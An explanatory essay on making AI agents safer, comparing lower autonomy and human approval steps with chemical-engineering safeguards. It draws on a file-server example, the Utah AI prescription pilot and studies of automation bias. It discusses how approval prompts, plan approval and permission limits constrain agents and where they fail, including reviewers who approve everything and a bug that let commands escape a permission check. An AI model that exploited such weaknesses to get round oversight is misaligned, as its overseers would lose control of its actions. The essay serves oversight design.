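# Lowering an AI system's autonomy as a safeguard: when human approval reduces risk and when it removes the hazard

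## The four kinds of safeguard and the levels of AI autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. An agent can run commands on a computer, edit files or send messages. Some of these actions do damage when they are wrong, so organisations often lower their agents' autonomy, which means having them act less by themselves and involve a person more. They usually do this by adding an approval step, where the agent must wait for a person to accept or reject a proposed action.

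The chemical industry has a well-developed vocabulary for judging protections of this sort, much of it dating from the 1970s. According to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), accidents in that decade led to many of the safety techniques and regulations now in common use. One was a 1974 explosion that killed 28 people at a plant in Flixborough, England. Chemical engineers sort safeguards into four kinds and rank them by how far a plant can rely on them. Protections that depend on somebody's attention usually come last, so the ranking matters to anyone who plans to make an AI agent safer by having a person watch it.

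### Hazard and risk

Safety engineers distinguish "hazard" from "risk", although the two words mean much the same thing in ordinary speech. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, defines a hazard as a physical or chemical characteristic that has the potential to harm people, the environment or property. His examples include the fast-spinning blade of a lawn mower, a cylinder of compressed air, and the toxicity of chlorine gas. A hazard belongs to the material or to the conditions of its use, so it remains until somebody changes one or the other. If we drop the words "physical or chemical", the definition also applies to software, where a hazard is any property of a system that can cause harm, such as an account's permission to erase every file on a server.

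Risk brings in chance. The glossary of CCPS, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an engineers' body, treats risk as a measure of both how likely an incident is and how much harm it does. In its simplified form this is a product:

risk = frequency × consequence

If a plant releases gas once a year and each release kills one person, the risk is one death a year. A safeguard can reduce either the number of releases or the deaths per release. Preventing half of the releases halves the risk, but each remaining release is as deadly as before.

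*Hazard and Risk*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, gives a more everyday example. Water spilled on the floor of a room is a slipping hazard. A barrier across the entrance makes the risk very small by keeping people out, but the hazard is still there, and anyone who gets past the barrier could slip. Mopping up the water would remove the hazard.

### Four kinds of safeguard

Hendershot explains the four categories with a rotary lawn mower, whose hazard is a sharp metal blade turning at high speed.

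An inherent safeguard eliminates the hazard, or makes it too small to do serious harm. A gardener who swaps the mower for a string trimmer, which cuts grass with a whirling cord, no longer has a blade to worry about. (Hendershot also suggests sheep or goats, and concedes that animals bring safety problems of their own.)

A passive safeguard leaves the hazard in place and puts a barrier between it and people. On a mower, this barrier is the deck, the housing over the blade. The blade spins just as fast, but the deck's shape and position keep hands and feet away from it. The deck doesn't need to detect anything or be switched on to work.

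An active safeguard detects a dangerous state and responds to it. Many mowers, for example, have a "dead man" switch, which disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle. The switch protects the operator only if the mechanism detects the release and the blade disengages in time.

A procedural safeguard depends on people following rules, checking or responding. Hendershot's example is training the operator to wear steel-toed shoes and safety glasses. The shoes count as procedural, though they are at least as solid as the mower's deck, because they protect only an operator who has put them on, while the deck is in place every time the mower runs.

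These four safeguards are generally listed in order of reliability, because the more reliable ones need fewer things to go right. According to the process-safety consultancy Primatech, a passive safeguard is generally more reliable than an active one because it has no activation mechanism that could fail, and procedures rank below both because people are more prone to error than equipment is. The National Research Council similarly attributes the robustness of inherent and passive measures to the little monitoring or interaction they need.

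A second advantage of inherent measures is that they can limit how bad the worst accident would be, even if everything else fails. Safeguards of every kind can make that accident less likely, but only inherent ones can set this limit. For example, if a tank never holds more than one tonne of a chemical, an accident can release at most one tonne from it.

Hendershot says the order holds "usually (but not always)". A design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, and a change that removes one hazard may introduce another. For example, replacing a flammable, toxic solvent with supercritical carbon dioxide removes the fire hazard, but the new process needs high temperature and high pressure, which are also hazards. The categories are not always sharp either. Suppose a runaway reaction can reach 120 pounds per square inch in a vessel that can withstand 200. Hendershot counts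 the vessel as passive because the pressure can still arise, but the National Research Council notes that some engineers would call such a design inherently safer. The label matters little in a case like this, as long as everyone agrees on what the protection depends on.

Most plants need all four kinds. *Chemical Safety Alert* (2015), from the US environmental and workplace-safety agencies, EPA and OSHA, describes a typical storage tank. The operator keeps in the tank only the minimum amount of the dangerous chemical that the process needs, which is an inherent measure. A passive containment structure catches any spill. Active alarms and controls detect a rising level and react to it. Operating and maintenance procedures make an overfill less likely and keep the other safeguards working. The alert compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese: each has holes, the procedural slices have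 more of them, and an accident requires holes that line up through the whole stack.

So procedures are still worth having, but their low rank means they should not be the first choice, and US law now reflects this. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (2026), refineries and chemical plants with large enough stocks of listed substances must consider inherent, passive, active and procedural measures in that "order of preference", and must comply by 10 May 2027. Some of these plants, such as those with a recent serious accident, must also put a measure in place. They may use active and procedural measures instead of a passive one if the combination reduces risk at least as much. They may rely on a procedural measure alone only when nothing higher on the list is practicable. The Environmental Protection Agency has proposed limiting the required analysis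 to newly designed and built processes, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026).

### How engineers take a hazard away

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries, did the most to develop the inherent category. In his 1977 lecture "What you don't have, can't leak", Kletz asked whether plants needed their large stocks of flammable and toxic material, and argued that engineers should try to eliminate hazards before building systems to control them. Engineers now usually describe four strategies for inherent safety.

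- To minimize is to keep less hazardous material or energy in the system, ideally so little that the release of all of it would do no significant damage.
- To substitute is to replace a hazardous material or reaction with a less hazardous one.
- To moderate is to use a material in a less hazardous form or under milder conditions. In one neutralisation process that Hendershot describes, a 28 per cent solution of ammonia in water took the place of pure ammonia, and the distance that a hazardous cloud could drift downwind after a leak fell by a factor of up to ten.
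- To simplify is to remove needless complexity, so that people have fewer opportunities to make a mistake.

Kletz uses slightly different terms for the same ideas ("intensify" for minimize, "attenuate" for moderate). One of the examples of simplification that EPA and OSHA list bears directly on approval steps: a designer should eliminate situations in which an operator must intervene rapidly to prevent an accident. Process engineers regard the need for a timely human response as a design weakness to remove if they can.

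### What an approval step looks like

The other set of ideas comes from work on AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment. The model proposes an action, and the program around the model carries it out. The program can stop before carrying out the action and wait for a person.

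Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, stops for approval by showing a short question on the screen. The guide *Permission Modes & Tool Allowlists* gives the example "Allow Bash: npm test?", a request to run a software project's tests using Bash, a program for typed commands. The person can approve that one request or type a single letter to allow all future uses of the tool. The second choice is convenient, but the agent can then do anything with that tool without approval.

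The surrounding program enforces these permissions, not the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, written instructions influence what the model attempts but do not change what the program allows. The stop itself is therefore fairly reliable, though it can have faults like any software. In November 2026 Anthropic fixed a fault that could let part of a specially built command escape the permission check, according to the list of changes in Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026).

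How often the agent stops for approval depends on its settings. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has three common approval policies. Under "untrusted", it asks before running any command outside a trusted set; under "on-request", it works freely within a fixed boundary and asks when it needs to go beyond it; under "never", it does not stop for approval. Claude Code has a similar range, and its default has changed. According to Morph's list, sessions since 28 September 2026 begin in an "auto mode", which uses an automatic classifier, unless somebody has configured another mode.

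### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and its reach (what its tools, data and permissions let it affect). A highly capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The five levels are named after the user's role. In this scheme the user may be another AI agent, but in what follows the user is a person.

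Feng and colleagues describe one agent handling one request, a piece of economic research, at all five levels to show that autonomy can vary while everything else stays fixed. The same exercise works with a more routine job, such as helping an administrator clear old files from a company server that is running out of space.

At level 1 the administrator is an operator. She runs the clean-up herself, decides which folders to look at and in what order, and calls on the agent when she wants help. The agent might suggest a command that lists every file nobody has opened for two years, or summarise the contents of a folder. It deletes files only when she tells it to.

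At level 2 she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the work. For example, the agent might take the old log files while she keeps the database backups because she knows which ones matter. Each can see the other's progress. If the agent starts doing something foolish, she can take over its share at any moment.

At level 3, the administrator is a consultant and no longer does the hands-on work. The agent plans the job and carries it out, asking her for knowledge and preferences it lacks, such as whether the finance department still needs its exports from 2019. She can pause the agent and ask for changes, even to steps it has already finished, but she steers it through messages and may be unable to take direct control.

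At level 4 she is an approver. The agent contacts her only when it needs a password, meets a failure it cannot resolve, or reaches an action that requires her approval. She listed deletion as one of those actions before the job began. The agent searches the server, selects files by its own criteria, and asks her to answer yes or no to deleting, for example, 4,300 files from an archive folder. As a consultant at level 3, she would have helped decide which files were worth keeping, but at level 4 the agent has already made that choice when it asks for her approval.

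At level 5 she is an observer. The agent finds, selects and deletes the files, and if one is locked, it tries another way or moves on. She can read the log, but her only control is an emergency switch that shuts off all of the agent's activity. By the time the log shows a wrong deletion, the file may be gone.

Agents at lower levels also ask the user for approval when they need it, but at level 4 giving approval is nearly all the user does. Feng and colleagues consider level 4 ideal for work with many lower-stakes decisions, and recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that demands expertise. This is somewhat at odds with the common practice of relying on approval prompts for the actions an organisation fears most. Feng and colleagues also leave open how to keep a disengaged user at level 4 from "meaningless rubber stamping", and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential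 enough to need approval. They see a case for level 5 mainly where people's involvement would make the result worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment and cannot affect the world outside.

Feng and colleagues write that a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval from the user to do so, even though the level 5 agent may look more dangerous. On the server, too, the approver's agent differs from the observer's only in needing one answer from the administrator. Which kind of safeguard, then, does a designer add by moving an agent down this scale?

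## Testing whether a cut in autonomy leaves the hazard in place

The test for classifying a cut in autonomy compares the worst the agent can do when the reviewer approves everything it proposes with the worst it could do with no reviewer. If the two are the same, all of the protection came from the reviewer's attention, and the measure is procedural.

The agent on the file server works through an account that can erase every file, so at level 5 it could wipe the whole server. At level 4 it must ask the administrator before deleting anything, but it could still wipe the server if she approved every request. Moving it from level 5 to level 4 therefore adds a procedural safeguard. If she instead left the agent at level 5 but removed the account's permission to change the backups, the agent could not destroy them, however carelessly she supervised it.

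The test assumes a reviewer who approves everything, because its purpose is to find out how bad the worst accident could be. Few real reviewers approve everything, and even an imperfect one prevents some accidents. If lowering autonomy makes the worst accident less severe even under this assumption, something besides the reviewer is providing protection, and the next step is to find out what that protection needs in order to work. A program that scans commands and blocks the dangerous ones is an active safeguard because it has to recognise the danger, whereas withholding a permission from the account works even if nobody recognises the danger.

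Some recent work on AI safety shares the engineers' preference for removing hazards. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply it to the most advanced AI models in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) criticize AI researchers and developers in *Unsafe at any AUC* for giving too little attention to designing hazards out.

### Autonomy and reach

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rate agents on two five-level scales, which makes it easier to see what a given safeguard changes. The first scale measures autonomy, with levels adapted from those of Feng and colleagues. The second measures reach, which Safin and Balta call agency, and an agent at one level can typically do everything at the levels below.

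| Level of reach | What the agent can do | On the file server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reason and draft from material that a person supplies, without tools | Comments on a list of files that the administrator pastes in |
| 2 | Use safe local tools, with no access to external systems | Runs a script in a sealed-off workspace to sort that list by age |
| 3 | Read external sources without changing them | Searches the server's folders itself |
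| 4 | Make changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts and pending records | Moves old files to a holding folder, from which she can restore them |
| 5 | Make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions | Erases files permanently |

Safin and Balta count a new tool as extra reach only if it lets the agent accomplish more of its task. That test is too narrow for judging safety. An agent that clears out old files doesn't need an email account, but if it has one, the worst case has to include any email it might send.

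Four example agents show the combinations of low and high autonomy with low and high reach. The "baseline" has little of either. A person gives it a document's text, receives a plain-language summary, and manually transfers the result to another system. The "supertool" has little autonomy but extensive reach. It can update a database record or send a formal notification, but a human operator triggers every step. The "autonomous monitor" continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings on an internal dashboard without anyone's involvement, but it has read-only access to outside sources and cannot alter official records. The "transformative agent" has both autonomy and reach. It might carry out an entire procurement, writing to official records at every step, while a person watches and may intervene.

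Safin and Balta see the transformative agent as the most valuable of the four in theory and the hardest to deploy in practice. An organisation that wants one and doesn't dare run it can retreat in two directions. It can keep the tools and have a person trigger each step, which gives it a supertool, or it can keep the autonomy and take away the ability to change records, which gives it a monitor. These look like comparable concessions, but the test separates them. An operator who triggers every step that the agent suggests leaves the supertool able to do all the damage that the transformative agent could. The monitor cannot falsify a record even if nobody looks at the dashboard for a month. (It can still mislead a reader who trusts a wrong briefing, so it is safer with respect to one hazard and not all of them.)

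Safin and Balta treat autonomy and reach as partly interchangeable. They sketch curves of equal "viability" along which a designer can allow an agent more reach by giving it less autonomy. The curves are qualitative, and viability includes compliance with laws that may require human involvement in any case. The trade is uneven for safety, because a team that lets an agent make payments on the condition that a person approves each one has raised the largest possible loss and has only a procedural safeguard against it.

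### Why approval does not make an action reversible

An approval step gives a person control over an irreversible action by letting them decide whether it happens, which is a common argument for having one. It doesn't make the action reversible. Safin and Balta point out that reversibility depends on how the tool works and what a rollback would require. If the server erases files permanently, a deleted file is gone whether the agent erased it unprompted, the administrator approved the deletion, or she typed the command herself. To make deletion reversible, she has to change how the server handles it, for instance by having the server keep deleted files for 30 days.

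In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe reversibility as decreasing when an agent's permitted autonomy rises. At the middle of their five levels, an action must have a person's approval, be reversible, or come with some means of limiting the damage, so approval can stand in for reversibility. The first idea is partly right, because people tend to discover a loosely supervised agent's mistakes later, when the 30-day rollback period has ended or other work has come to depend on the error, and the mistakes are harder to repair. Supervision can therefore help people use a rollback while they still have one, but it cannot create one. Zheng and colleagues themselves contrast a change to a source-code repository, which programmers can undo, with a command to an industrial chemical process, which they cannot,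 and that difference holds at every level of autonomy.

Safin and Balta do not quite keep to their own rule either. In one worked example, an agent at a public-sector organisation sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible department. They class sending these emails as reversible, and observe that the recipients form a natural layer of error correction. But nobody can unsend an email. A misdirected document does little harm here because the recipient will probably notice the mistake and pass the document on. This protection again depends on somebody's attention, and it fails if recipients accept whatever arrives.

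### Four ways to involve a person

Per-action approval is the clearest example of a cut in autonomy that can leave the hazard in place. If an agent asks before each deletion and the administrator approves every request, the server still ends up empty. Requiring many approvals offers less protection than it might seem to, because a single command can delete one file or a whole disk.

With plan approval, the agent submits a plan for the whole job and, once the reviewer accepts it, works without further interruption. She has only one chance to object, and she sees only a description of the work, which the agent may not follow. A program could hold the agent to the plan, for example by blocking deletions outside the three folders named in it. That would protect against an agent that strays from the plan but not against a bad plan, because a reviewer who approves everything would also approve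 a plan to delete every folder.

With a veto window, the agent announces what it is about to do, waits perhaps half an hour, and goes ahead unless somebody objects. This measure is also procedural, because the worst case is unchanged if the reviewer never objects. It is weaker than per-action approval when the reviewer is unavailable, a difference the test doesn't reveal. If the administrator is asleep, an agent that needs her approval does nothing, but an agent with a veto window goes ahead once the wait is over. Anyone comparing two procedural measures should therefore also ask what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond.

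In operator mode, level 1 on the autonomy scale, the agent acts only on the administrator's instructions. If it still holds the account that can erase everything, it is a supertool, and the hazard remains because it may misread an instruction and erase the wrong folder. Operator mode removes that hazard only if the administrator also takes the account away, so that the agent suggests commands and she types them. The agent's reduced reach is then what removes the hazard, since without the account it could not erase a file at any level of autonomy.

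Zheng and colleagues report that ExxonMobil runs two of its own systems one level of autonomy below the highest that their technical abilities would allow, but the lower level removes a hazard in only one of them. The first system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It keeps its tools, but a supervisor must approve consequential repairs, because an ill-judged repair can corrupt other data downstream. A supervisor who approves everything lets the corruption happen, so the lower level is a procedural safeguard. The second system answers questions about oil and gas wells for engineers, who have some 20,000 written reports to review each year. It takes no action on any physical or production system, so the worst it can do directly is give a wrong answer. An engineer who believed every answer could still put the wrong equipment down a well, which cannot be reversed. The company has removed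 the hazard of the agent acting by itself, but it relies on automatic checks and the engineer's judgement to guard against bad advice.

### The Utah acne pilot

A medical pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 combines several of these measures. In Nolla Health's app, an AI writes a patient's first prescription for acne treatment. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that physicians review its work in three stages. Separately, the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

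According to the company's description in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two licensed physicians independently review every prescription for the first 100 patients, and both must approve it before it reaches the patient. If both approve everything, the patient receives whatever the AI wrote. The safeguard at this stage is therefore still procedural, though having two physicians makes a missed error less likely.

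In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. Even a physician who catches every error could catch one too late to prevent harm, since the patient may have been using the wrong treatment for days. This review is also a procedural safeguard, which can cut the harm short and expose a fault before it affects more people.

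After that, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample of prescriptions each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has escalated. If the sample is random, a single bad prescription has a 90 per cent chance of being left out of it. If the AI makes the same mistake with 22 patients, the sample has about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90), although the physician still has to recognise the mistake. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to look for recurring faults, but it does little to protect any particular patient.

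To move from one stage to the next, the company must reach 95 per cent agreement with the physicians, have no serious adverse events, and obtain the state's written approval. These conditions are sensible, but they concern how often things go wrong, and 100 patients are too few to reveal a rare harm. If the AI's prescriptions seriously harmed 3 per cent of patients, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that none of the first 100 was seriously harmed (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

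The list of treatments, by contrast, is an inherent safeguard against some drugs if the program that issues prescriptions can select only from that list. Even if the physicians approved everything, the worst result would be an unsuitable topical treatment, which might irritate a patient's skin or cause an allergic reaction. No patient could be prescribed isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The list's protection against such drugs stays the same even as the physicians review less at each stage.

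If the list is only a rule, the classification changes. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets the company use its legal relief only for the services outlined in its proposal. This gives the company a strong reason to keep to the list, but a contract doesn't stop a program from issuing a prescription. If the AI were able to prescribe any drug, and only its instructions and the company's promise kept it to the list, physicians who approved everything would let the wrong drug through. A regulator judging such a pilot would want to know whether the AI is unable to prescribe drugs outside the list or only forbidden to.

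According to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026), the pilot also accepts only people with mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a human doctor. The app analyses facial photographs and produces an "acne severity score". If that score triggers the referral, the referral is an active safeguard that works even when the reviewing physicians approve everything, but only if the app correctly identifies the cases it can't handle.

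Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) already describe handovers of this kind in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, an early attempt to apply four engineering safety strategies to machine learning. The strategies are inherently safe design, safety reserves (margins against error), "safe fail" and procedural safeguards, a list that differs somewhat from the chemical industry's. They class handing uncertain cases to a person as safe fail, because the model declines to answer where it might be wrong. But a model's apparent confidence means little in a case unlike anything in its training data, so they recommend always sending rare combinations of features to a person. For example, a rare skin disease that resembles mild acne might get a low severity score, and the app would then not refer the patient.

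### Whether a slower agent is a milder hazard

Lower autonomy arguably reduces the hazard itself, because an agent that waits for a person acts less often. This looks like the inherent strategy "moderate", because a slow agent may be milder, as ammonia in water is milder than pure ammonia. Suppose an agent working alone would delete 1,000 files an hour, and a reviewer takes one minute over each file. The agent can now delete at most 60 files an hour. If it goes wrong and somebody notices after an hour, the company has lost at most 60 files instead of 1,000.

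That calculation holds only if the reviewer takes a minute per request. A reviewer who spends two seconds on each can approve 1,800 an hour, which is faster than this agent works, so the slowdown almost disappears. A user of Claude Code who chooses to allow all future uses of a tool removes the wait entirely. The delay depends on the reviewer's attention, whereas a 28 per cent ammonia solution stays at 28 per cent when nobody is watching the tank. The number of requests may not limit the damage either. In the level 4 example, one approval from the administrator was enough to delete 4,300 files.

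Slowing an agent becomes moderation in the engineers' sense when something other than the reviewer enforces the limit. Suppose that the server itself refuses to delete more than 50 files a day. A reviewer who approves everything can now lose at most 50 files a day. The largest possible loss is then:

largest loss = actions allowed per day × largest loss per action × days until somebody stops the agent

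A daily cap fixes only the first of these quantities. If "one deletion" can mean an entire disk, the cap does little, so the server must also limit the size of each action. The number of days still depends on somebody noticing, unless the server also enforces a total. Together, these limits would hold equally well for an agent at level 5. The argument from moderation therefore supports enforced limits on rate and size, but not the approval step itself.

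Lower autonomy can still reduce risk considerably. Mitchell and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Safin and Balta, argue that risks to people rise steadily with autonomy, and that semi-autonomous agents under meaningful human oversight offer a better balance of risk and benefit than fully autonomous ones. This is usually right for an agent whose reach stays the same, because taking the reviewer away removes a chance to catch mistakes without improving the worst case. The approve-everything test doesn't contradict their claim about risk, because it checks whether the hazard remains.

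The claim that more autonomy means more risk is a poorer guide when the choice is between agents with different levels of access. Suppose an agent with unlimited access to a company's bank account would make one mistaken payment of $1 million a year, and a reviewer stops nine in ten of these mistakes. The average loss falls from $1 million to $100,000 a year, but each mistaken payment that gets through still costs $1 million. A second agent also makes one mistaken payment a year and has no reviewer, but the bank will release no more than $10,000 a year from its account. This agent has more autonomy than the reviewed one, yet it loses a tenth as much on average, and no single mistake can cost $1 million. The comparison also favors the reviewed agent by assuming that a person would actually stop nine in ten bad payments.

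## Estimating how well people catch errors in what an AI proposes

A reviewer who stops nine in ten bad payments has a miss rate of 10 per cent. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through:

miss rate = dangerous actions approved ÷ dangerous actions proposed

An organisation considering an approval step needs a realistic estimate of this rate, and it can't assume that the rate will be low for a conscientious expert. Useful evidence comes from people who worked with automated advice in other jobs, including plant operators, teachers, fact-checkers and child-welfare staff. Some accepted advice they had good reason to reject, while others gave sound advice too little weight. This evidence mostly concerns the quality of a single judgement, before any decline in scrutiny over many requests.

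### Automation bias and complacency

People who supervise a reliable machine tend to watch it less closely than they should, which psychologists call complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on both and concludes that they overlap, because both depend on where a person directs attention.

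People become complacent about an automated task when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. An administrator who answers support calls while an agent deletes old files will give most of her attention to the calls, because they can't proceed without her. This is a sensible use of her time if the agent's last 200 deletions were correct. It causes harm only when the agent makes a wrong deletion, and she can't tell in advance which one that will be.

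Automation bias can affect the administrator even when she stops to answer a request, because she can accept the agent's proposal instead of checking for herself. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that result. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when the administrator approves the deletion of a folder whose name shows that it holds current contracts. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. An approval step gives her a chance to avoid commission errors but does little about omissions, because she gets no request to refuse if the agent doesn't recognise that an action is dangerous.

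Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, so telling reviewers to check carefully is unlikely to help much. Working conditions seem to matter more. In earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance, while being accountable to others for a decision reduced it.

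### When the AI has already chosen the action

More automation usually improves results while the automation works and worsens them when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) defends the idea, which rests largely on a meta-analysis their group published in 2014. The group pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the degrees from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how closely two rankings agree. Tau runs from −1, when one ranking reverses the other, to +1, when they match.

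The average tau between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 while the automation worked, and −0.34 after it broke down and people had to take over the task by hand. For situation awareness, a person's grasp of what the system is doing, it was −0.29. Tau measures how consistently the results moved in one direction, not how far they moved, so −0.34 doesn't mean that people performed 34 per cent worse. Only five of the nine experiments that tested a breakdown showed worse performance with more automation.

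An approver faces a different failure, in which the agent still works but proposes something wrong. The group treated following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, so the −0.29 figure is closer to the approver's case than the figure for breakdowns is.

The group also looked for a point at which the trade-off gets worse. They divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying the action out. The trade-off was sharpest where automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average tau was 0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after it broke down. The second figure is less reliable because it seems to rest on only two of the six experiments. A plausible explanation for the boundary is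 that people have to keep track of the situation to select an action themselves, but not to receive one the system has selected.

On the file server, an agent that stops at analysis tells the administrator which folders nobody has opened for two years, and she decides what to delete. An agent that selects actions asks whether it may delete 4,300 files. Moving the agent from level 5 to level 4 therefore leaves it on the riskier side of the boundary. The administrator can again stop a deletion, but she still doesn't do the work that would have taught her whether to stop it. To return to the safer side, the agent would have to report its findings and leave the choice to her, much as it does at level 1.

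Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke similarly argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that designers of AI decision aids often set out to support a person's decision but end up automating it, which risks turning that person into a passive supervisor.

These conclusions are inferred from studies of older kinds of automation. None of the 18 experiments tested an approval step for an AI agent, and 14 of them used students as participants.

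### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Professional operators might do better than students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures with a computerised aid set to different degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the lumberjack prediction. The crews' workload did not change as predicted, and they handled failures no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

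Wickens and colleagues raise five objections. The most important for approval steps is that the computerised aid kept working when a valve in the simulator failed to close. The experiment therefore tested whether crews with a good assistant could manage a fault in the plant, not whether they would notice bad advice from the assistant. More automation might well help people find a fault outside the aid, just as a reliable agent might help an administrator find a failing disk.

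Another objection is that the researchers measured situation awareness by asking the crews how important various readings were. The usual method is to ask what the readings are. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. This casts doubt on the study's most surprising result, the rise in awareness.

The remaining objections are weaker. The crews reported feeling more "out of the loop" with more automation, which fits the lumberjack effect, though people's impressions of their own performance can be wrong. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in how they handled failures. It also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and handling failures. That hardly matters to an approver, who needs to know how people cope with failures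 whether or not routine work improves.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, answer that researchers have caused confusion by defining automation failure too narrowly or too broadly. They review three aviation safety events that do not fit the narrow definition. Automation can cause harm while working as designed, for example when a faulty sensor gives it wrong readings. An AI agent could follow its instructions perfectly and delete the wrong files because the server's access log was wrong. A good test of reviewers should include such cases. But in these cases the automation itself does something wrong, which the aid in the simulator apparently did not.

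Other nuclear experiments had results closer to the 2014 pattern. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures, and found that operators using highly automated procedures performed well with less mental effort but had poorer situation awareness. Wickens and colleagues themselves say that whether the effect applies to complex real work is still an open question. Someone planning an approval step can reasonably assume that a reviewer who receives finished proposals will understand the situation less well than one who works them out, without assuming how much less.

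### Teachers who saw a wrong grade

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested something much closer to an approval step. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. In half of the conditions, the exercise had four of its five answers correct and deserved 8, so the proposed grade was too harsh. In the other half, it had one correct answer and deserved 2, so the grade was too lenient. The researchers also randomly attributed the grade to either a human colleague or an AI system. The teachers then gave the grade they thought was right.

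The error was easy to find because a list beside the exercise marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so a teacher only had to count. The experiment therefore tested whether teachers would overrule a grade more than whether they could spot a subtle mistake.

The researchers measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 in place would be three points away.

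| Proposed grade | Attributed to | Average distance from the fair grade | As a share of the original error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | Colleague | 1.4 points | 46% |
| Too harsh | AI | 1.6 points | 53% |
| Too lenient | Colleague | 1.9 points | 64% |
| Too lenient | AI | 1.8 points | 60% |

The best-known result is that the AI label left more error in the harsh grades. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the increase at 0.30 points, or 22 per cent of the error left under the human label. Without that adjustment, the averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14 per cent. With lenient grades, the label made no statistically significant difference. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), Megalokonomou suggests the results differ because, when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence".

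The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the result. In the statistical analysis, teachers' views of the grader's ability account for about 73 per cent of the effect, and Goulas and colleagues take this to mean that the AI label made a harsh grader seem more competent. Yet they report that teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both conditions, which is hard to reconcile with that reading. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice.

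Harshness may not have the same effect in other settings, either. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that sometimes contained human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. The direction of an error can affect whether reviewers catch it, but a designer can't assume that they will always miss the same kind more often.

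For an approval step, the last column of the table is more informative than the 22 per cent. Somebody who approves an agent's actions always knows that an AI proposed them, so the effect of changing the label matters less than how much error remains. Even with the correct answers marked in front of them, teachers removed only about half of the average error in the harsh condition and less than half in the lenient one. The lenient grades look reassuring in the comparison between labels only because teachers corrected them about equally poorly under both labels.

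These percentages don't show how many teachers missed the error. A remaining error of 53 per cent could mean that about half the teachers left the 5 untouched and the others corrected it fully, or that nearly all of them moved part of the way. No group graded the exercise without seeing a proposed grade, so some of the remaining error may reflect how these teachers normally mark. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that professionals will use all the evidence in front of them.

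Goulas and colleagues found the clearest deference to harsh AI grades among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. An organisation might otherwise pick people like these to supervise its agents. The differences between groups are uncertain, though, because some of the confidence intervals overlap.

### People who give the AI too little weight

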